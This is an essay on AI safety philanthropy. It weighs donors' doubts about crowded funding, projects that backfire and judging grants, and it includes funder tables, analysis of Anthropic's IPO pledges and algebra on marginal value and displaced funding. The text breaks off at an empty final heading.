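# Why donors hesitate to fund AI safety: crowded funding, projects that backfire, and judging the work

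## The three doubts and the decision they bear on

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse a system or the system acts against its developers' intentions. Private donors have paid for much of this work since the field began. Many others who take the danger seriously decline to give, and they usually cite one or more of three reasons: the field already has enough money, some of its projects may do harm, and outsiders cannot tell good work from bad.

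AI safety projects vary a great deal, and even the few funded by ACX Grants cover most of the range. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander runs this programme through his newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, and it funds anything from deworming drugs to tax reform. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced $15,000 for training language models to report honestly on how they reach decisions, $65,000 for an Australian group that works on AI legislation with members of parliament, and $30,000 for a team that presents scenarios of future AI to policymakers in the European Union. The previous round, announced in *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), included $59,000 for Apart Research, which helps new safety researchers get started.

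### Who pays, and how they choose

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. People with less to give can pool their money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk and other threats to humanity's future. AI companies and governments also pay for safety work.

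Grantmakers, the people who read the applications, have no single method. In one 2024 round, twelve "recommenders", including Alexander, advised on Tallinn's money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A fund manager who answered the forum question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* described a simpler method, in which each manager used a shared spreadsheet to enter a vote and a suggested sum for every application.

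Grantmakers rarely calculate the value of a grant from scratch. In the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one grantmaker explained that he keeps in mind a rough "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth making, and compares each application with it. If an applicant wants five times as much money, the grantmaker asks whether five breakeven grants would do more good.

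The breakeven grant marks a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. A funder with such a bar can turn applicants away even when it has money left. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants and accepted 37.4% of all applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The average grant was about $37,000, so some donors other than foundations can make grants of this size too.

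### Who is giving

Small donors give out of their salaries, and the time it takes to investigate where to give is worth a lot relative to the gift. A week spent investigating where to send $1,000 can easily be worth more than $1,000.

A wealthy non-specialist can pay for advice, and one cheque may decide whether a project exists. Alexander is a well-documented example. He put $250,000 of his own money into his first round, and other people's contributions brought the total to $1.5 million. He had no professional background in most of what he was funding.

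People who work in the field hear about projects early and have some idea of what might be wrong with a research plan. They also know the applicants, as friends, colleagues or rivals. Alexander's 2025 round included grants to two of his own evaluators, for projects outside AI safety, and he brought in an outside funder on both. Even with very little money to give, someone in the field may be better placed than a millionaire to give it well.

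### Where the doubts come from

Alexander came close to stating all three doubts in one paragraph of *ACX Grants Results* (2021), which announced his first round of grants. The paragraph gave reasons he might have turned down the unsuccessful among 656 applicants. In some cases he had found nobody qualified to judge the proposal. In others, a reviewer feared that success would put a tool into the wrong hands, and his half-joking list of those hands included "AI capabilities researchers". He also passed some projects on to other funders who suited them better.

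His list differs somewhat from the three doubts donors now raise about AI safety. It covered every field from antibiotics to voting reform, and passing an application to a better-placed funder is milder than believing that a whole field has enough money. His experienced reviewers also gave a more complicated argument, which he was not sure he believed. They argued that clever applicants must know about the specialist funder in their area, so they are probably using ACX as a backup, and ACX should treat a refusal by that funder as a sign to refuse them too. In a few marginal cases, applicants lost grants because of this reasoning.

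About six weeks later, Alexander (2022) wrote about AI in particular in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*: "Right now AI alignment has lots of cash". Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. He expected Open Philanthropy, Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Tallinn to compete to fund any really good charity in the area. So when one came to him, he wondered why they had not already funded it and, if they had refused, whether he was in any position to overrule them. The Long-Term Future Fund offered to take every good AI proposal he received, and another person offered to pay for whatever that fund did not want. The essay's examples of projects that might do harm come from other fields. Research on gender norms might provoke a backlash in the countries it was meant to help. One evaluator admired what a biology proposal would let people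 do with viruses, but another thought of bioterrorism.

By early 2024 Alexander had a rule against funding alignment projects. He passed over several alignment applications that he could not fully evaluate and pointed the applicants towards a grants programme at OpenAI. He then broke the rule for Apart Research and for the organisers of a workshop, who would distribute $40,000 to promising work by the participants, so he did not have to choose the projects himself. In autumn 2025 he was making AI safety grants again and credited three AI evaluators by name. The evaluators were probably the reason he resumed, though he did not say so.

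The belief about money also appears without the other two. In December 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, argued against the "semi-popular belief" that donations to reduce global catastrophic risks merely replace money that major donors would have given.

### What each doubt claims

People express these doubts more as feelings than as claims, but each can be restated as a claim that could turn out to be false.

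**Crowding.** Some donors think AI safety already has so much funding that another $20,000 would change almost nothing. Their doubt is about marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average good done by each dollar so far. The first smoke alarm in a flat may save the people asleep in it, but a sixth adds little except false alarms.

Crowded funding can limit what a new donation achieves in two ways. The best projects may already have all the money they can use, leaving only weaker ones for a new donor. Or the donation may go to an excellent project but change little, because the project would have raised the money anyway. What would have happened without the donation is called the counterfactual. Similarly, driving a friend to the station when a bus was due in ten minutes saves her only ten minutes.

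A donation "funges" with another funder's money when that funder would have paid for the same thing but sees the donation arrive and spends the money elsewhere. If a grandmother pays a student's rent, and his parents cut his allowance by the same sum and mend their roof, she has in effect paid for the roof. On the donation page for his 2024 round, Manifund's *ACX Grants fund*, Alexander warned that if other people added a lot of money, he might trim his own $250,000 to save some for later rounds. He offered not to if a donor minded.

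The crowding claim is false if good projects are short of money. It is also a much weaker reason not to give if the money a donation displaces funds something nearly as good.

**Harm.** The claim is that the project is net-negative, meaning its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. This is judged by the odds at the time of the gift, so a project that turns out badly may still have been a good bet. The harm need not be dramatic. Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) mentions grantmakers who had funded a lobbying group that looked excellent from outside, and who now worried that it was doing net damage by drawing attention away from better groups.

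The doubt about projects that backfire has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow one is that a particular project would do more harm than good, and a close look at that project can refute it. The broad one is that so many projects in the field do more harm than good that funding one without vetting it is a bad bet. A donor can be satisfied about one project and still hold the broad doubt about the rest.

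The doubt about **judgment** is that a donor, with the time and contacts she has, cannot choose well among AI safety projects. It is about the donor rather than the field, so it can be true of one donor and false of another. It also depends on what counts as choosing well, since choosing better than a fund's managers is much harder than choosing better than a coin toss.

Alexander measured something close to this for biology. His five biology evaluators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. His own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. Five biologists could share a mistake, but he was plainly missing something they could see.

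The biologists also missed things. After the committee had approved the science of one proposal, a friend who invested in start-ups asked why the team's earlier backer, known for funding its teams well, had not given them more, and why an impressive executive was no longer mentioned in recent reports. None of the biologists had raised either question. Besides lacking answers, a donor may not know which questions to ask.

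The usual remedy is deference, which means giving someone else's judgment weight over one's own, wholly or in part. A diner defers when she lets a friend order for her because the friend knows the restaurant. She is still deferring in part if she rules out the shellfish.

These claims are about different quantities, which a little algebra makes plain. Let *v* be the good that a project does per dollar, negative if it does harm. Let *s* be the share of a donation that really adds to the project's budget, and *w* the good per dollar of whatever the displaced funder buys with the rest. A donated dollar then achieves:

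*s* × *v* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

Crowding means that either *s* is small or both *v* and *w* are small. Harm means that *v* is negative. The judgment doubt is that the donor doesn't know any of these numbers.

In an invented example, a project has a *v* of 4 units of good, the displaced money would achieve 1, and other funders would have covered three quarters of the donation, so the donor's dollar achieves 1.75. If she then learns that nobody else would have paid, *s* rises to 1 and her dollar achieves 4. But if *v* were −4, the same discovery would take her from −0.25 to −4. Learning that a project needs the money is therefore good news only if the project deserves it, and a donation to a harmful project does less harm if other funders really would have paid.

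The more projects differ in value, the more a donor gains from being able to judge them. If she can fund one of two projects that nobody else will fund, one worth 4 and the other worth −4, and she can't tell them apart, her expected impact is 0. If she can pick the right one three times in four, it is 2. If the projects are worth 4 and 3 instead, choosing at random gives her an expected 3.5, and perfect judgment would add only 0.5. So a donor who is sure that nothing in the field does harm doesn't need to know much else about it, as long as the good projects are about equally good.

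### A donor with $20,000

A hypothetical donor has $20,000 to give this year. She works outside AI safety, thinks advanced AI could do severe harm, and has perhaps two free weekends to decide.

She can give to a named project. The sum is more than half of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022 and early 2023, so it could matter a good deal to a small team. But she would face all three doubts on her own, and would have to find out who else was likely to fund the project, whether the work could backfire, and whether the people were any good.

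If she gives to a fund, its managers decide most of those questions for her. She still has to choose the fund, which takes a different kind of judgment, and if a larger donor is topping up the same fund, her gift can lead that donor to give less there too.

She can also wait, which makes sense if she expects to know more next year or better projects to be short of money then. But waiting doesn't help a team that has to decide this spring whether to carry on.

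Or she can support another cause. In 2022, Alexander used as a benchmark the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that about $5,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would save a life. At that price, her $20,000 would save about four people, and she could arrange the donation in an afternoon without judging anyone's research plan.

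## How much money AI safety has, and from whom

Funders now give AI safety far more than they did a few years ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what thirteen funders each gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026. These amounts add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
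|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its budget for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | A target on a page Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | not listed | $100M | A plan, with over $60M raised by August |
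| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons (new platform that several funders share) | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11M | Projection from the first ten months |
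| GTR AI Safety Fund (German foundation) | not listed | $10M | One year's share of a €50M commitment |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from the first ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly money its predecessor had left |
| **Total** | **$566.2M** | **$1,852M** | |

Manifund runs a website where people post projects for donors to fund, so it is one of the thirteen funders and has an interest in how donors see the field. But because it depends on donations, it has little reason to make the field look richer than it is.

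### How far to trust the totals

Coefficient's figure matters most, but it is one of the least precise. The $1 billion is its 2026 budget for all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics as well as AI. Its public records for 2026 showed about $287 million from the two funds that Manifund counts towards AI safety. Those records omit at least three large AI grants: $160 million to the organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Including these grants, outsiders can trace about $527 million in AI funding.

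If Coefficient gave nothing more to AI safety in 2026, the field's total would be about $1.38 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million also didn't arrive, the total would be $1.13 billion, still about twice the 2025 figure. An outsider can't tell whether funding has doubled or tripled since 2025.

The 2025 total has gaps too. Manifund does not know how much Coefficient gave in unpublished grants. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the $324 million publicly listed for its entire main AI fund. The Astralis row is blank for 2025, although Astralis had given out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months. Gaps like these make the growth look steeper than it was.

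Several of the smaller 2026 figures are probably too high. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum, and it also covers animal welfare and other causes. Manifund's table lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Trace, a grants database Manifund also runs, lists an estimate of $25 million.

Manifund warns that some dollars appear in two rows. For example, Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. But even if every dollar in the rows for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were a repeat, the 2026 total would fall by only $68 million, or less than 4%.

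The table also leaves out many sources of funding. It lists thirteen funders, while Trace covers more than 800. It omits governments, people who give directly to a project, and the safety teams inside AI companies. It also omits the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### Growth since 2023

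Many donors formed their views of AI safety funding from figures that are now out of date. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, and the Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave roughly $32 million more before FTX went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023. Under its new name, it gave seven to nine times as much in 2025, depending on whether one counts one of its funds or both. When Scott Alexander judged AI alignment well funded in early 2022, the field had a small fraction of the money it has now. He may still have been right, because there were also fewer people and projects to fund. But a donor who last looked at the field in 2023 would underestimate its current funding by hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

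### Money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each in the largest share offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They closed that day at $97.17, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*.

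Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 1.69 billion between them, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so at the offer price the promise is worth about $112 billion. That is sixty times everything Manifund expects from its thirteen funders in 2026. The value of the promise moves with the share price, however. In March, with Anthropic valued at $380 billion, the same promise came to $37.8 billion in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

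World Journal reported that Anthropic's listing documents describe the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They could also fulfill the pledges by moving shares into a donor-advised fund, and charities might then receive nothing for years. A donor's contributions to such an account are irrevocable and usually bring an immediate tax deduction, but she can recommend grants from it whenever she likes.

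Anthropic's founders and other holders of more than 0.5% of the company cannot sell freely for up to a year after the listing. Most other holders are restricted for 180 days, until the middle of May 2027, although staff who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

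Gifts from Anthropic's employees could be very large. About half of the employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their donations with shares, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate, and one for each that newer staff donate. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company's contribution is firmer than the founders' promise because it has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, but it still depends on employees going through with their gifts.

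The rest of TechCrunch's $156 billion is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. Donors should be careful about counting this as money for AI safety, because the fund's stated purpose is to increase AI's benefits to humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study what AI does to workers. Anthropic owns the fund outright as a limited liability company. Unlike a charitable foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, as The New Indian Express explained in *From Carnegie to Claude*.

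Very little of this money had reached anyone by the end of November 2026. Takvim reported in *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) that the founders had not yet distributed any of what they had promised. Anthropic had given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, but neither is related to AI safety. Earlier, in 2025, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had invested in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit.

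Earlier pledges give some reason for caution. Members of the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies found that the combined wealth of the original American members had grown by 283% over fifteen years, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of what they gave went into private foundations. They have not broken their promise, since they have the rest of their lives to keep it, but charities that budgeted for the money in 2012 would have waited years for it.

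There are also reasons to expect faster giving this time. Moskovitz started giving while still building his career, and many Anthropic employees think the next few years will decide how AI turns out. Adam Nash expects these employees to give sooner than earlier generations did, though he runs Daffy, which sells them donor-advised funds.

Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference. If the founders gave AI safety 1% of their pledged $112 billion each year, it would get $1.1 billion a year from them, about 60% of what the field expects in 2026. If they gave to malaria nets instead, or waited until they retired, AI safety would get close to nothing from them for a long time. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that AI safety will get a good part of the employees' money, though global health and animal welfare are also popular with them.

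The OpenAI Foundation is further along, but little of its giving is public. It holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. OpenAI has put off its own share listing until 2027. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, biological and cyber defence, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had still not published a list of those grants, and safety projects had no way to apply. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, which include curing diseases. The $250 million in Manifund's table is therefore a guess, because nobody outside the foundation can yet count its safety grants.

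### Who gives, and what they pay for

Coefficient provided 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Its share for 2026 would be 54% if the whole $1 billion went to AI safety, or 38% counting only the $527 million that can be traced. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, mainly because the others are increasing their giving even faster than Coefficient is. But Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was larger than the $157 million that all the other listed funders together gave in 2025.

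The table also understates how much depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz is paying $29 million and Jaan Tallinn $34 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz is also a backer of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has acknowledged the problem, and in October 2025 it called for more funders to correct its "blind spots".

Established charities doing technical research have had the most success raising money. Coefficient's technical safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. FAR.AI, which tests how AI systems fail, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Its five main supporters included Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone considering a $20,000 donation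 to such a group has good reason to wonder what it would add.

Advocacy and lobbying depend on individual donors more than research does, partly because of American law. A private foundation such as Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying. Anthropic has said that the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving either. Individuals can use their own money to fund both lobbying and election campaigns.

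The claim that advocacy is short of money comes mostly from people who raise money for it or advise donors to give to it. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. A refusal could equally mean that Coefficient thought the work was bad. Advocates for stricter rules do have some rich supporters. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and by March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates. Political work therefore has money, but it comes from a few people and one AI company, whose money some advocates would not want or would not be offered.

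2025 was a bad year for small and new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year up to 2024, made only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million, replaced it. The outgoing managers cited institutional friction as part of the reason, particularly around grants to individuals and to work close to policy.

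Other funders have since moved in. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, and Coefficient has opened a programme for founders of new safety organisations. But even with so much money in the field, promising small projects still miss out. grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in a round that closed in July. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 proposals, so at least 58 of those got nothing from that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 58 would have cost about $1.8 million, a thousandth of what Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. Some may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't guarantee quality.

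### AI companies' spending

People who think AI safety is short of money often compare its funding with what AI companies spend. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The amount due within twelve months is about 38 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders are expected to give in 2026.

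The comparison is good evidence that society as a whole isn't spending lavishly on AI safety. The field's dollars also buy less as the companies grow richer, because researchers who need to run experiments on large models have to buy the same scarce chips as the companies, and charities compete with the companies for staff. Meanwhile, there is more to check as the companies build more AI systems.

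The 38 to 1 ratio doesn't show whether the field is crowded, because it doesn't measure how many capable safety researchers still lack a salary. Most of the companies' money goes on data centres, while safety charities spend much of theirs on people, and there is no reason the two budgets should be equal. A city can spend a thousand times as much on building bridges as on inspecting them and still have enough inspectors. Manifund's table also leaves out the safety research that the companies fund themselves.

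## What an extra donation changes when large funders are present

An extra $20,000 can still do good in a field expected to receive $1.85 billion in a year. Whether it does depends on how quickly the good uses for money run out and whether someone else would have paid for the project the donor picked.

### How quickly good uses run out

Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so each further dollar usually buys a little less. Economists often describe this with a logarithm. If *S* is the field's yearly spending and *k* is a constant, the total value of the work is:

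*V* = *k* × ln *S*

The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, *k* / *S*, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good but halves the value of the next dollar. A rise from $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion, roughly the growth between 2025 and 2026 by Manifund's count, would cut the value of the next dollar to a third. If spending reaches only $1.13 billion, that value would fall to about half.

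Even at a third of its earlier value, a donation to AI safety may still do more good than the alternatives. On this assumption, a donor who believed in 2025 that AI safety did ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets should still believe it does more than three times as much. If she had believed it did only twice as much, she should now favor bed nets.

The logarithm is a convenient guess. If the value of the next dollar falls only with the square root of spending, tripling spending leaves 58% of that value, and if it falls with spending to the power of 1.5, tripling leaves 19%. Over longer periods, the logarithm gives results that are hard to believe. Spending has grown about 200-fold since 2017, so the last dollar spent that year should have done about 200 times as much good as the last dollar of 2026. Some early grants were extraordinary, but even the least promising grant made in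 2017 would have to have been that much better.

More likely, *k* has grown. It rises when new problems appear that money can help with, or new teams appear that can work on them. If *k* triples along with spending, the next dollar does as much good as before. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives some reasons to think *k* is rising: newer AI models have given safety researchers better tools, more qualified researchers want to do the work, and politicians are more willing to listen. Coefficient's technical safety team more than tripled its grants between 2024 and 2025 and reported that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If *k* had stayed fixed, the last of those dollars would have been worth less than 30% as much. However, the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced much.

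Some evidence, however, suggests that extra money would go to weaker projects. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its staff looked for technical safety projects they had missed. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there, wrote that they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent ones were ready to fund. In global health, some funders publish their bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness they require of a grant, and these bars have fallen as funding has grown. GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient halved its own, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). I would be surprised if AI safety funders could triple their spending without lowering their bars too.

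A curve for the whole field also doesn't show the large differences between projects. A gift of $20,000 is less than 0.03% of Coefficient's latest grant to Redwood Research, but it could support a new researcher for several months.

### When someone else would have paid

Let *f* be the share of a gift that a large funder would otherwise have covered, and *w* the value per dollar of that funder's marginal grant, the least valuable one it still makes. With *v* still the project's own value per dollar, the earlier formula for what a donated dollar achieves becomes:

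(1 − *f*) × *v* + *f* × *w*

Suppose the donor gives $20,000 to a project with a *v* of 3, and *w* is 1. If *f* is 0.8, the project's budget grows by $4,000, the large funder has $16,000 more to spend on other grants, and the value of her donation is 1.4 per dollar. If *f* is 0.1, the budget grows by $18,000 and the value of her donation is 2.8 per dollar, twice as much.

If *f* is 1, her dollar achieves 1, because she has in effect given it to the large funder, and it is worth as much as that funder's last grant. It would achieve nothing only if that grant were worthless or the funder never spent what it saved. Donors who complain that their money would "just funge" often mean that it would achieve nothing, without showing that either condition holds.

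Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. If a donor funds a project that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, the money this frees may not do any good until later, or it may leave AI safety altogether, since Good Ventures also funds other causes.

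*f* can even be negative. Many of Coefficient's main grantees want less than half their money to come from Good Ventures. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures is willing to give more, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give one more. Then *f* is −1, and the donor's dollar achieves 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If the limit were 40%, her dollar would let Good Ventures give only 67 cents more. Her dollar leads to no extra money from Good Ventures if it is giving less than the limit allows, or if another outside donor would have given the same dollar.

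To guess *f*, a donor needs to know why the project is short of money. Muehlhauser listed four reasons why Coefficient may think well of a group that still has a gap:

- The group wants money from other funders. Here *f* is low and may be negative.
- The group could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Here *f* is 0, so the whole gift adds to the budget, but Coefficient thinks *v* is below *w*. The donor does better than its last grant only if she is right and Coefficient is wrong.
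- Coefficient funded the group recently, and the group has found new uses for money since. Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months, so *f* is low for now.
- The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or an expansion. *f* may be high, and the gift may mostly bring money forward by some months.

He added that outsiders sometimes don't know that a group has just had a huge grant approved. There are also groups Coefficient doesn't think well of, which have funding gaps because funders looked at them and said no. These cases all look the same to a donor, who sees a promising group asking for money. But she can learn a good deal from one email asking when the group last applied to a large funder, what the answer was, and what it will do without her money.

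### Openings for small donors

In December 2024, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker disputed the belief that individual donations only replace money large funders would have given, and pointed to four kinds of giving where large funders leave room for individuals. Two years later, some of those four examples hold up better than others.

One was work that needs independent money. A group working on European policy is more credible with visibly European funders, and a conservative group with conservative ones. A donor in Madrid can therefore give a Brussels think tank credibility that Dustin Moskovitz can't, and that a donor in Ohio mostly can't either. But a small gift does little for a group's independence by itself. If one funder provides 80% of a $2 million budget, another $20,000 lowers that share to 79%. The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies, has also moved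 into European and Asian work with far larger sums.

Another was work that large funders cannot find or assess in time, but these funders have become much faster. BlueDot Impact now decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, according to Manifund. About forty people can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund out of a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when that scheme began. Coefficient approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute twelve days after the first conversation. Some funders are still slow, such as the Transformative AI Fund, which aims for six to eight weeks and warns applicants that it is currently taking longer. But a donor with two free weekends will seldom decide faster than BlueDot, so she has to hear about a project before the funders do, or persuade someone to apply who otherwise wouldn't.

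Legal limits have held up better. American law lets one person give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 directly per election cycle, counting the primary and the general election. Once a billionaire has given $7,000, he can't give that candidate more, so *f* is close to 0 for the next person's gift. He can still pay for his own advertisements, which serve some of the same purposes. Only citizens and permanent residents may give, the gifts are public, and with the November 2026 elections over, most of the money couldn't be used until 2028.

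The last opening was the large amount of work that the major funders had decided not to support by the end of 2024. Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can have experiences, outreach in high schools, and groups linked to the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. An adviser on Jaan Tallinn's grants that year estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. With *f* near 0, a donor who funded the best project just below that higher bar could expect to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant.

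The same adviser suggested particular groups, and several of their funding gaps have since closed or shrunk. FAR.AI, which he thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding, raised more than $30 million in 2025. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) reports that MATS, which trains new safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient. Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons can also reach some projects that his foundation avoids, because several prominent rationalists help assess applications there.

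Conservative groups were still short of money in October 2025, when Coefficient used them as its example of good work that may not suit Good Ventures. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, was one hoped-for source of funding. It once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seems never to have arrived. Funding gaps therefore exist, but a donor who relies on a list from 2024 may well give to a group where *f* has since risen from 0.1 to 0.8.

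### Can outsiders do two to five times better?

In October 2025, Coefficient, the largest AI safety funder, wrote that it can typically recommend to other donors grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

It gave four reasons. First, Good Ventures turns down some outstanding projects because they do not suit it. Second, policy groups benefit from having varied funders, and some can take more from Good Ventures when others give too. Third, Coefficient has blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of it. Fourth, AI safety as a whole is underfunded, since philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to climate work as to AI safety.

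The comparison with climate cannot support the claim, because if the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grants are better too, and the ratio between an outsider's grant and Good Ventures' doesn't change. The other reasons can support it, and the matching effect is an especially strong one. With *w* at 1 and a true one-for-one match, a project needs a *v* of 1.5 for the donor's dollar to achieve 2, and a *v* of 3 for it to achieve 5. Without a match, the project would need to be two to five times as good as Good Ventures' last grant for the same results.

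Coefficient didn't publish a list of the grants behind the figure or a calculation, so outsiders can't check it. Coefficient also has an interest in the answer, since the post invited donors giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, wrote the post, according to Jeremy Klemin, who edits Coefficient's newsletter. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million.

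On the other hand, Coefficient is best placed to know what Good Ventures turns down and why, and it isn't flattering for an adviser to say that its main client's last dollars do much less good than other donors' could. I take the claim as decent evidence that such grants existed in 2025 for donors who had Coefficient's help. It is much weaker evidence about what a person with $20,000 will find on her own, because she is far below the $250,000 threshold and the projects she hears about are not the ones Coefficient picked out. The figure is also a year old. Coefficient has since greatly expanded its AI grants, which may have lowered *w* and raised the ratio, but other funders have been filling the gaps that produced it.

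### Moving gifts from research to lobbying

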